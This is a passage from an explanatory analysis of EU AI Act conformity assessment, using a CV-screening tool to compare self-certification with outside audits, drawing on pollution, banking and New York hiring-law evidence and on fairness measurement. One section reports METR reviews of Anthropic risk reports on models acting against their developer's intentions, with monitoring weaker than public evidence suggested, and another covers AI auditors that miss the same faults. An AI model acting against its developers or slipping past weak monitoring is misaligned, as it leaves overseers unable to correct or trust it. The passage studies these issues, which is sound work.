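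A system can change in important ways while its accuracy stays the same. Replacing the CV tool's language model need not create a new system, but changing how the tool explains rankings to recruiters might, even if every score stays the same.

Ferrario also considers it impractical to foresee every permissible change, especially for generative AI, and proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one level of trustworthiness. Small changes within a level would be tolerable, but a drop to a lower level would prompt reassessment. Ferrario offers this as a concept, not as a validated compliance procedure. It would spare providers many needless reassessments, but a combined score can let higher accuracy offset lower fairness, as in result B. The Act's requirements apply separately, so a change plan should keep a separate limit for each measure even if the provider also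 calculates an overall score.

The Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, which Ferrario regards as a gap. If 200 employers run the CV tool with different settings and model versions, a bias test at one may be weak evidence about the others. The provider should record which versions and settings each test covers, so that if one employer finds a fault, the provider knows which of the other 199 to warn.

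## Whether independent auditors find more than self-assessors

An outside auditor might be stricter than the maker of the CV tool, which checks its own work. But no assessments have yet been completed under the AI Act, so nobody can compare what providers and notified bodies find in the same systems. The closest evidence comes from pollution control, banking and a New York law on hiring software. It suggests that using a formally independent auditor achieves little if the client chooses and pays the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

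### When skipping the work pays

Suppose the maker of the CV tool can save €400,000 by skipping most of its bias tests, but faces a €3 million penalty if an authority finds out. Skipping the tests pays on average if the chance of detection is below about 13% (€400,000 / €3 million).

The chance of detection depends on how many tools authorities examine and how often they notice missing tests. If they examine 5% of such tools each year and spot the missing tests in half of those examinations, the chance of detection over five years is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. At that rate, skipping the tests is slightly cheaper for the company. If authorities examine twice as many tools, the chance rises to about 23%, and running the tests becomes cheaper.

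The threshold also depends on how much the company can lose. If detection would cost it another €1 million in sales, the threshold falls to 10%. A start-up with only €500,000 can't pay a €3 million penalty, so skipping the tests is profitable for its owners unless detection is at least 80% likely. Few companies make this calculation explicitly, but a team in a hurry can skip tests anyway, and nobody will correct the omission if authorities rarely check.

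Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, also model the customer's role. In their model, a vendor decides how open its system is to checks and how much it does to prevent harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A customer that can't easily switch to another product gains little from learning about problems with this one, so it monitors less. The vendor responds by meeting the visible requirements for a sale and doing less to prevent harm than it should. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

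In the model's worked example, harm has a 60% probability if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor's efforts reduce it to 37%. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures aren't predictions about real vendors. But an employer that has built its whole recruitment process around the CV tool is in much the same position as the model's customer with high switching costs.

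### Auditors whom the client pays

A notified body that refuses a certificate may lose the client's renewals and surveillance visits, and perhaps other clients who hear about the refusal. It can be lenient without taking a bribe, by accepting an ambiguous test result or recording a serious fault as a suggestion for improvement. While most of the AI standards are missing, a lenient assessor can usually find a defensible reason for its reading of the law.

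Reputation should discourage lenient auditing, but only if buyers can tell a careful auditor from a careless one. An employer who sees a notified body's number after the CE mark can't tell how careful that body is. Some providers may even prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

Auditors also risk lawsuits, although courts reached contradictory decisions when patients sued over the PIP breast implants. A rejected job applicant would have an even harder case, since she would need to show that a better audit would have changed the employer's decision. Finally, a notified body faces the serious threat of losing its accreditation or designation, and with it this line of business, but the authority has to discover the bad audits first.

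### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had several such safeguards on paper. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, and many plants choose and pay the firm themselves. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. This was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

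Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to buy such an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

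- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

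The colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

In the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk.

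In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the work.

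For AI, the experiment's main limitation is that it compared two kinds of third-party audit and included no plants that certified themselves. It therefore shows that the terms of an audit can decide whether it is honest, but not that audits find more than self-assessment. Pollution is also easier to judge, because two people can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit, and there is no such limit for "sufficiently representative" training data. However, a chimney's emissions change from week to week, while a stored version of the CV tool stays the same, so repeat checks might work even better for AI, at least for accuracy and error rates.

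Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, a problem that better auditors can't fix. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty.

### Default estimates at German banks

Banks provide evidence on whether self-assessors make more favourable estimates when they stand to gain, even if a supervisor has approved the method.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) offers an unusually good test of this. From 2007, large German banks began to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, but they could do so for a loan portfolio only after the supervisor had approved its model. For several years, therefore, two large banks could lend to the same company and both estimate the probability that it would default within a year, while only one used its estimate to set capital.

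When a bank's risk estimates set its capital requirement, they were 22 to 29% lower than those of a bank with nothing to gain, for the same company in the same year. For example, if the bank with nothing to gain put the risk at 0.5%, the other would put it at about 0.37%. Across all loans whose capital requirements were based on banks' own estimates, using actual default rates instead would have raised the requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The gap was wider at banks short of capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the portfolios for which they reported lower risk, which suggests that their lending staff had a more realistic view of the risk.

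The banks' estimates for existing customers hardly changed when their loans moved to the new approach, so the banks didn't simply lower their estimates at the switch. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

A provider can get a flattering result without anyone lying, which should worry AI regulators more than outright fraud would. The developers of a CV-screening tool, for example, might test it on applicants for office jobs because those files are the easiest to get, try several definitions of "suitable", and stop looking for problems once the accuracy figure is high enough. Each decision could be defensible, but the reported accuracy would still be too high.

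The study also doesn't compare self-assessment with outside review. The banks' risk managers had to keep validating these models, and the supervisor had approved them, so the 22 to 29% is what got past both. The data end in 2012, before the European Central Bank's large review of internal models.

In a later survey of the research, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that more distance between banks and their supervisors limits how far banks can exploit their discretion. They also see advantages in simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which doesn't require estimating risk. An AI equivalent might be a mandatory common test for all CV tools, using data the provider hasn't chosen. It would be cruder than a test designed for the product, but much harder for the provider to tune in its own favour.

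### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes the customer responsible for the audit. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only whether a tool's results differ by race or gender, so they wouldn't show that a tool gives lower scores to older or disabled applicants.

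For that study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required disclosures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

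The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city to complain about a hiring tool reached the right place.

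The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

The department found one problem and the state auditors found 17 at the same companies, which is the closest this evidence comes to a direct comparison. But both reviewers were public bodies and no company paid either of them, so independence from the companies can't explain the difference. The state auditors probably looked harder, and they had good reason to, because they were checking the department as well as the employers. Neither the study nor the Comptroller's report shows whether the audited tools became fairer.

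The New York case shows the risk of relying on mandatory audits alone. If a company can decide that the law doesn't apply to it and nobody questions that decision, the auditor's skill makes no difference. The AI Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk creates a similar problem, although the registration requirement at least lets authorities see which companies have used the exemption.

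### What the developer holds back

An auditor can judge only what it sees, even if it is honest and well paid. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The reviewers had read the internal version, which contained material not in the public version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples missing from the public version of the risk report led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the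 public version could have reached the same overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. This makes the review more credible, but when companies can veto reviews, the published ones are hard to interpret as a group because the public never sees those that were blocked.

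METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up research to a dangerous degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether important findings depended on what was missing. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the extra access made. METR had also reviewed the company's February report on research automation and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

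These reviews concerned a frontier developer, one that builds the most advanced general-purpose models, and none was a legal conformity assessment. A notified body has legal rights to evidence, but if the maker of the CV tool voluntarily hires a private auditor, the two have to negotiate access, much as in these reviews. The contract should at least let the auditor state what it asked for and didn't receive.

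### When the auditor uses the same model

Auditors increasingly use AI in their audits. An auditor of the CV tool might have a language model reread 10,000 rejected applications and flag any rejections that seem unjustified. If that model is from the same family as the one inside the tool, both may misread the same two-column CVs or undervalue the same foreign degrees, so the auditor's model would not flag the resulting rejections.

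Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from probability theory to show how much this matters. If the audited system and the auditor each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If a self-assessor and an outside auditor each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are statistically independent, 4% of faults escape both (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16).

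| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Of 20 faults the system misses, the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The auditors in the first and third rows both catch 80% of all faults, but the one in the third row catches half as many of the faults that the system missed, which are the ones the provider is paying it to find.

Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much if they tend to miss the same problems. By a formula from survey research, n auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, this never exceeds two, however many auditors are added. Using models from different suppliers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent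 votes. Those judges were rating text, not auditing systems, so the correlation in a real audit could be higher or lower.

A person who rereads the CVs, or a simple program that checks whether the tool extracted every job title, doesn't share the model's components, but either can still fail on the same CVs as the model because some cases are hard for any person or program. In an older experiment that the paper also cites, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would by chance.

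Under the proposed rules, an auditor that doesn't disclose which model it uses can't get credit for using a different one. Adopting this would take almost no effort. A provider could require disclosure in the contract, and a notified body could name its models in its report.

### Ways to get better audits

| Remedy | What it is meant to fix | What the evidence shows | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
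| Assigned auditors | Providers picking a lenient assessor | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Few bodies to choose from, and not all have the right skills |
| Pooled fees | Assessors depending on the client's money | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Someone has to set a fee that covers very different systems |
| Random repeat checks | Careless or false audits that nobody notices | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | The provider must keep the tested version and data |
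| Published reports | Buyers who can't tell good audits from bad ones | Few employers in New York published any | Trade secrets, and reports that reveal little |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors without the skills or impartial procedures | Certified auditors in Gujarat still misreported | Covers management systems, not individual products |
| Stronger market surveillance | Self-certified systems that nobody checks | Weak checks in New York missed most possible violations | Finds faults only after sale |

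**Appointment and payment.** Ghanem and Al-Bander rank auditors by who controls them. From lowest to highest, the levels are the system's own operators, a second team in the same organisation, an outside firm that the audited company pays, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. A notified body under Annex VII has enforceable rights of access, but the provider chooses and pays it, so it falls between the top two levels. The arrangement for systems under the AI Office comes closest to assigned auditors, but the provider still pays.

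Providers could pay into a pooled fund instead of paying their auditors directly. Each provider would pay a fee based on the type of system, and the fund would pay the auditor it assigned. The fee would have to be high enough to support a thorough audit, because an assigned auditor on a low flat fee has a reason to finish quickly. For now, few auditors, if any, would be available for random assignment.

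**Repeat checks** would be easier to introduce, because providers could keep choosing their own auditors. Suppose a full assessment costs €60,000 and a second body can repeat the accuracy and bias tests for €15,000. Repeating those tests for one assessment in five would add €3,000, or 5%, to the average cost. The authority that designates notified bodies could commission the checks and use the results when deciding which bodies keep their designation. The first assessor shouldn't know which of its assessments will be checked.

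Publishing audit reports helps only if they contain information buyers can use. Burnat and Davidson note that companies can negotiate which data and measures an audit covers and what the auditor may publish. A useful report on the CV tool would name the version, the jobs and languages tested, the error rates by group, the faults found and the evidence the auditor couldn't get. Most of this can be published without revealing how the model works.

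ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Its impartiality rules are useful, and an accredited body is a safer choice than an unaccredited consultant. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it doesn't mean that anyone has tested the CV tool for bias. It also gives no presumption of conformity. Accreditation shows only that an auditor is able to do the work properly, so someone would have to repeat the checks to find out whether it did.

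### When self-certification can do better

Suppose the law requires an outside audit, but the auditor is lenient and objects to missing tests only 10% of the time. The company that can save €400,000 by skipping its bias tests would then risk very little by leaving them out. If the auditor objected, the company wouldn't pay €3 million. It would run the tests and lose a few weeks. If 100 companies did this, about 90 would get a certificate without testing their products for bias.

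Suppose instead that companies certify themselves, but authorities examine enough tools to give any company that skips the tests a 23% chance of being caught and paying the full penalty. The expected penalty is €690,000, which is more than the tests cost. A company that weighs the costs will therefore run the tests, even though authorities examine only a minority of the tools. Surveillance can influence companies whose tools are never examined, so it can affect more companies than a lenient audit, which affects hardly any.

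A weak audit can also do harm. In Gujarat, plants paid for audit reports that the regulator considered so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. In Europe, a bad certificate might be worse than none if it leads an authority to spend its limited time on products without one.

The case for self-certification rests on assumptions that won't always hold. Penalties discourage companies from knowingly cutting corners, but they do little about mistakes a company doesn't know it is making. A developer who sincerely believes that past invitations are good labels will sign the declaration. Penalties also come late, after the tool may have rejected thousands of people, and they hardly deter a start-up that has only €500,000. A competent audit before sale has clear advantages in these cases.

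Auditing and enforcement can work together. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because accurate audits were backed by real penalties. Without enforcement, the audits would have given the regulator better data but left the plants with little reason to change.

This argument for self-certification depends on strict surveillance, which Europe doesn't yet have. Authorities check few products of any kind, and they have no experience with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply to CV tools in December 2027, authorities could start modestly, by testing a random sample of self-certified recruitment tools each year. They could rerun each provider's own bias tests on the version in use and add a few hundred new applications. The results would show how often the authorities' tests confirm the providers' figures. The Commission will need that information when it considers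 whether to require assessment by notified bodies for more of the uses in Annex III. If notified bodies assessed some of the same tools without seeing the providers' results, the Commission would also learn whether they find more problems than the providers do.

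## Where the comparison with medical devices and bank models fails

By rerunning a provider's tests, an authority could check whether the reported figures are right. But to decide whether those figures are good enough, assessors of medical devices and bank models rely on conditions that many AI systems lack. The difference is greatest for systems used to assess people, such as the CV tool. Most of the differences below affect the fracture software less, because it has a clinical standard to be measured against and a notified body.

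### Competing measures of discrimination

There are several reasonable ways to measure discrimination, and they can contradict one another. By contrast, when a bank's model underestimates defaults, the error can be measured in euros. A reviewer of software that detects fractures has to weigh missed fractures against needless scans, but doctors agree on how to count both.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In Group A, 50 are qualified, and in Group B, 30 are. The CV tool selects 40 from each group and takes qualified people first.

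| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Qualified applicants whom the tool selects | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 40 of 40 (100%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The tool satisfies "demographic parity" because it selects applicants from both groups at the same rate. It fails "equal opportunity", which requires qualified applicants in both groups to have the same chance of selection, because it rejects ten qualified applicants in Group A and none in Group B.

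Suppose the tool instead gives the same 80 places to the 80 qualified people. It makes no mistakes, and equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 50% for Group A and 30% for Group B. Under a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is only 60% of Group A's, so the tool fails this test. It could pass both tests by selecting 40 qualified people from Group A, and 24 qualified and 16 unqualified people from Group B. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 40%, and the tool would find 80% of the qualified people in each, but only by turning away six qualified people in Group B.

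The better measure depends partly on why Group B has fewer qualified applicants. If past recruiters undervalued the group's experience and the labels reflect their judgement, equal selection rates may be the fairer measure. If the job requires a licence that fewer people in Group B hold, there is a stronger case for equal opportunity.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a study with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs, points out that European law has no uniform numerical threshold for discrimination like the 80% rule. A court asks whether a practice puts people at a particular disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, and whether a legitimate aim and proportionate means justify it. Passing or failing a fairness test therefore doesn't determine whether a tool is lawful.

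Reperformance is still possible, since two assessors can calculate the same table. But they may disagree on the verdict, and a change plan or a backtest needs an agreed limit. A provider can at least choose its main measure and limit before testing, give its reasons, and also report the other measures. He and colleagues treat such limits as a way to flag risks, not as findings of discrimination. A harmonised standard could prescribe which measures to report, but the one on bias management was still a working draft in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

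### Outcomes that nobody observes

The example assumed that someone knows who is qualified. InfoJobs found it impractical to label candidates by hand across thousands of job offers. The alternative, using an algorithm's matching score, can build bias into the definition of "qualified".

Job performance would be a better test, but employers see it only for the people they hire. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) calls this the selective labels problem. Backtesting, one of the strongest checks on bank models, therefore works poorly for the CV tool. The paper also cites an investigation of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, only one of which had published validation studies.

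Banks have the same problem with refused loans, because they can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the problem in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, using data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo granted in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. A lender that tested its model only on customers accepted in the normal way would have had far too favourable a picture.

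Random acceptance is the most reliable remedy, and part of it could carry over to hiring. Few employers would hire people at random, but they could interview some rejected applicants chosen at random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses applications to a Fortune 500 company. MIT Sloan reports that the company received nearly 90,000 applications in 40 months and rejected about 95% of them, or roughly 85,500, at the first CV screen. Interviewing a random 1% of those rejected would have meant 855 extra interviews, or about 21 a month.

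If 5% of those interviewed proved suitable, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. The company could then estimate that it had overlooked between 3,000 and 5,500 suitable people, compared with only about 4,500 people interviewed in total. This estimate would be useful, although it would depend on the interviewers' opinions of candidates rather than on how well those candidates would have done the job.

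Li and colleagues propose a screening algorithm that selects some candidates whose quality is uncertain, often from under-represented groups, to learn how good they are. An auditor could use the results but would need to know each candidate's chance of selection, because these candidates aren't a random sample of everyone the old method rejected.

Statistical correction carries over less well. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of training a model to allow for refused applicants, and only four, including their own, did better overall than ignoring the refusals. Correcting the evaluation worked better. Their evaluation method repeatedly assigns probable outcomes to refused applicants, based on the applicants' existing scores, and measures accuracy across everyone. On a common accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this cut the estimate's typical error from 0.123 to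 0.011.

The method needs plausible scores for the refused applicants, and it works best when the recorded data explain the refusals, as at Monedo, where approvals were fully automated. Recruiters reject people partly on unrecorded impressions. In the researchers' simulations, unrecorded reasons made the estimates less accurate, though still better than ignoring the refusals. The company in the hiring study also had far fewer outcomes to learn from, because only about 10% of those who passed its screen accepted a job. It could therefore observe the work of roughly one applicant in 200.

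People who are hired tend to have similar test scores, which can make a hiring test look less useful than it is. Occupational psychologists have tried to correct for this by adjusting the test's measured value upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that earlier work had often adjusted too much, and that the tests predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed. The follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), describes the flaws in the earlier adjustments as previously unnoticed. Critics dispute the new estimates, so an auditor should be wary of any single corrected figure for the CV tool.

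**Test cases with known answers** let an assessor check a tool without the missing outcomes, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* proposes a framework for building such cases. An assessor could, for example, delete the required nursing licence from a nurse's CV and check that the tool ranks the original higher. Such cases can expose plain errors, but they can't show which of two licensed nurses would be better on the ward.

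### No capital to absorb the error

If a bank's model predicts that 0.5% of its €10 billion of mortgages will default in a year and 1% do, the bank loses €20 million instead of €10 million. Its capital of about €125 million absorbs the difference, so a supervisor can tolerate a model it knows is imperfect.

When a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant, she bears the loss, and nobody holds a reserve against it as a bank does against errors in its models. Checks made after the event, such as backtesting and tracking complaints, help her less than they help a bank, because finding the fault a year later doesn't get her the job. Patients have no such reserve either, but one with a missed fracture may come back in pain and get a second scan that finds it.

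A patient can get a second scan, and the nearest equivalent for a rejected job applicant is applying to another employer. Suppose each of five employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the probability is 20%.

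Real cases lie somewhere in between, but there is evidence that the buffer shrinks when employers share an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications to employers that used the same vendor's algorithm. More applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. In the largest earlier US study of first-round screening, where employers didn't share a screening procedure, such blanket rejections were about as common as chance would predict. The comparison isn't exact, because that study seldom sent an identical CV to several employers. An auditor who tests the tool at only one employer can't detect this harm.

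An employer can build a margin into its decisions instead. If the tool recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants, recruiters could also read the next 100 in the ranking and 50 drawn at random from the remaining 800. At five minutes each, this would take 12.5 hours. The next 100 would include many of the near misses, and the random 50 could reveal faults that push good candidates to the bottom, such as jumbled text from two-column CVs. A provider could also limit a new version to a few employers until the first results are in, much as the ECB withholds most of the capital benefit of a new model until it has investigated. These measures reduce the number of people harmed but don't compensate those who are still harmed.

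### No standing supervisor

The ECB monitors a large bank's models year after year, and the maker of the fracture software at least gets a yearly visit from its notified body, but the maker of the CV tool may never hear from an authority.

The difference lies more in how regularly regulators use their legal powers than in the powers themselves. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office extensive powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and give access to it. The Office can appoint outside auditors and fine a company that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also order a company to keep data, including logs that may otherwise be deleted after six months.

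The Office can use its general powers on its own initiative, even before it opens an investigation, but it does not have to visit any provider regularly. If the CV tool runs on another company's language model, a national authority will usually supervise the tool instead. Equality bodies can help in those cases because they can now request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it if necessary. But they will usually need a reason to look at a particular tool.

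Without continuous supervision, nobody outside the provider checks whether it has fixed known faults or notices when its figures differ oddly from its competitors'. A short annual return would restore some of this oversight, though the Act doesn't require one. The provider would report its current version, the number of people scored, error rates by group, how often recruiters reversed a ranking, and any faults still open. An authority would have to verify a random selection, because providers would be tempted to report favourable figures, like the German banks whose risk estimates were lowest where low estimates saved capital.

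### Control split among three companies

A bank that builds its own mortgage model also chooses the data, decides how to use the results, monitors the model and loses money when the model is wrong. A medical device manufacturer has less control over daily use, but it defines the device's purpose and is responsible for the whole product. Nobody has a comparable view of the whole system when a CV-screening tool is built on another company's model.

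| | Model supplier | Provider of the CV tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Builds a model for general use | Turns it into a ranking of applicants | Decides which jobs to use it for and how much weight a ranking has |
| Data | Chooses the text that trained the model | Chooses the test applications | Holds the real applications and hiring decisions |
| Human oversight | Has no role in individual decisions | Designs the screen and the override function | Decides how much time recruiters have, and whether they may disagree |

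Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats the model and the system as separate objects, gives the two companies separate duties, and adds further duties for the deployer. Each party may meet its own duties while the combination fails. Control can also shift after sale. In Ferrario's hospital case, the provider has sold its triage software to twelve institutions, and engineers at one of them change it through a technical interface outside the provider's oversight.

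This makes it harder to trace a fault to its cause. Suppose an employer's version of the CV tool rejects applicants with foreign degrees ten percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with local ones. The auditor reruns the same applications with the provider's default settings, and the gap falls to six points. When the auditor also switches to a different language model, it falls to one. The employer's settings seem to account for four points and the supplier's model for five. But the settings may amplify the model's errors, so changing the model first might produce a different split. The auditor should therefore try both orders.

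To run this test, the auditor needs cooperation from all three companies. The written agreement on information and technical access, which the 2026 amendments backed with fines, helps secure the supplier's cooperation. Open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models. It is unclear how the requirement will work for a start-up that downloads an open general-purpose model and has never spoken to the company that developed it.

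When a customer turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes its provider. The supplier must likewise help the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not change the system in that way. A supplier could put this ban in its standard terms, and a customer that ignored it would become a provider with no right to the supplier's help.

Both duties help the provider comply, but neither gives an outside auditor a right of its own. The provider should therefore name the auditor in its supplier contract and secure the employer's cooperation separately. An employer could test the tool on its own applicants, much as a US bank validates a vendor's model without seeing the code. The employer is also the only one of the three that can observe how recruiters use the rankings.

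### Sensitive data that auditors may not see

Bank validators work inside the bank and can use its customer records, and a notified body can inspect a medical device's clinical data. An auditor testing an AI system for bias needs to know which applicants belong to which group, but Article 4a of the Act bars the provider from sharing the sensitive data it uses for its own bias tests.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of compliance questions for providers, applies an earlier version of the same ban to outside vendors, auditors and cloud companies. It also asks whether third parties involved in testing meet equivalent security standards, which suggests that some outside help remains possible. The position of notified bodies is also unclear. Unlike private auditors, they can cite a right to full access to relevant test data under Annex VII, but neither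 the ban nor Annex VII mentions the other.

The ban covers only special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. He and colleagues note that age and gender are ordinary personal data, so an auditor can examine age and gender gaps under the usual data protection rules. An auditor can also use paired fictional applications, which show whether a name or a mention of a disability changes the tool's output, but not how real applicants from each group fare.

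For ethnicity, an auditor can sometimes draw conclusions from group totals alone. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops ways to estimate fairness, or set limits on it, when no complete data set exists. A simple example shows how limits work. Suppose the auditor knows the following about 1,000 applicants, but not who belongs to the minority:

| District | Applicants | Of whom minority | Selected |
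|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| South | 800 | 40 | 280 |

At most, all 20 people selected in the north and 40 of those selected in the south belong to the minority. The tool would then have selected 60 of the 220 minority applicants (27%) and 240 of the other 780 (31%). At the other extreme, it selected nobody from the minority and 38.5% of the rest. The minority's selection rate is therefore between 3.5 and 38.5 percentage points lower. The auditor has shown that a gap exists without seeing anyone's ethnicity, but can't say whether it is small or large. The calculation also requires accurate figures for applicants, who may differ from the district's residents.

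He and colleagues offer a more precise method, secure multi-party computation. After learning the result of an application, a candidate can choose to tell an independent third party, such as a research centre, their ethnic group. Software turns the answer into a number and splits it. If the code is 2, the software might add a random number, 7,413, and send 7,415 to the employer, while the third party keeps −7,413. Neither number reveals anything alone. The two sides then run a joint calculation that produces only group totals. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't see who took part.

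InfoJobs ran the calculation on nearly 1.8 million applications in about 46 minutes. But it used age and gender and acted as the third party itself, so the trial showed that the computation works but didn't test whether candidates would trust the arrangement. The method also assumes that the two sides don't collude. The candidates who answer may be few and unrepresentative. With 50 answers from a group and a selection rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

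This route has the legal advantage of not depending on Article 4a, because the third party collects the data with the candidate's consent under general data protection law. He and colleagues warned before the July amendments that the exception for bias testing covered only training, validation and test data, not a tool's results in use. The adopted text still ties a provider's permission to the rules on those data sets but doesn't tie a deployer's permission to them, so an employer may have more freedom than the provider to check results in use.

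If none of this is possible, the auditor has to let the provider run the test and trust its totals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) shows why that is a weak position. The researchers trained more than 3,000 small models and simulated audits on them, varying how much of each model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model when measuring fairness gaps, but access to the model's inner workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in an answer from a different case.

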